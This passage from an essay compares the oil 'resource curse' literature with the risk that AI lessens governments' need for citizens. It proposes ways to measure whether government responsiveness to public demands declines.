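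Smith and Waldner think the effect is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil may have helped some of these small monarchies survive as separate countries, which would have added several rich autocracies to the countries researchers compare. After correcting for this, they found no general curse. They point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly from natural resources and stayed democratic. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Mexico and Indonesia became democratic at the end of the last century despite being major producers.

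Mexico is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Ross measures oil income per person and counts Mexico's as modest because its population is large. A government may be able to do without taxes if it earns tens of thousands of dollars per citizen from oil, but not if it earns a few hundred. The disagreement over the Gulf monarchies is harder to resolve because they supply many of the cases of very high oil income.

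According to Ross, the most robust finding is that oil helps existing autocracies survive, and there is less support for the claim that it turns democracies into autocracies. Both sides agree on this. A country that has working elections and courts before oil money arrives may therefore keep them. For AI, this supports the reply that visible harm brings its own correction, at least in established democracies, and is a further reason to strengthen elections and courts early.

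The comparison could also understate the danger. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but an oil state still needs people to run its offices and guard its palaces, and AI might replace them too. Unlike a government that owns an oil field, one that taxes AI companies may come to depend on those companies and respond to their demands instead of the public's.

These studies also measure whether a country is democratic, which is not the same as b. An oil monarchy may respond generously when its subjects want cheaper fuel or more public jobs but refuse when they want an elected government. If AI has a similar effect, governments could be quite responsive to demands about incomes and services, and much less responsive to demands for the power to replace those in charge. Ross adds that researchers have not agreed on how oil produces its effects, so it is uncertain whether a reduced need for taxpayers is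 the cause.

### What would show responsiveness falling

A direct test would compare, over many years, what the public asks for with what government then does. Suppose that in one decade, net support of 40 points for more spending on an issue is followed by an average spending rise of 4 per cent the next year. If the same level of support is followed by a rise of only 1 per cent a decade later, government has become less responsive. A lasting fall in the ratio of spending growth to net support would show b falling, although the ratio is not b itself because survey points and spending are in different units.

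Such a test needs many issues as well as many years, because policy often stays the same for a long time and then changes suddenly. Comparing issues would also help identify the cause. Lobbying by AI companies might explain a decline in government responsiveness on AI alone. If the decline extended to parks, pensions and policing, it would be more plausible that government was less responsive because it needed citizens less. Researchers would still have to rule out older causes, such as legislative deadlock.

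Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, AI's share as a separate category, the complexity of new laws, and the use of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces. Most of these indicators would show whether governments and firms depend less on people, which they argue would weaken the public's influence. They also suggest measuring how well democratic processes influence outcomes, which is much closer to b. Researchers need both kinds of measure to test the argument. If labour's share fell sharply for twenty years and governments remained just as responsive, that would count heavily against it.

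Comparisons between places could give an earlier answer. Researchers could check whether regions that come to draw much of their revenue from AI companies become less responsive than similar regions that do not. Within a single government, they could compare departments that automate early with those that automate late. Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI systems' recommendations, but a fall in challenges could mean that people have given up or that the recommendations have improved. The share of well-founded complaints that lead to a changed decision would be more informative.

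The limits on data centres that American voters approved in November 2026 offer an early, narrow test of government responsiveness, because it is clear what those voters wanted. Researchers can record how often officials enforce the limits, how often courts strike them down, and how often state legislatures override them while residents still support them. If legislatures overrode many of them, that would show low responsiveness on this issue. To show that responsiveness had fallen, researchers would need to compare these results with what happened after similar local votes before the AI boom, such as those on fracking or large supermarkets.
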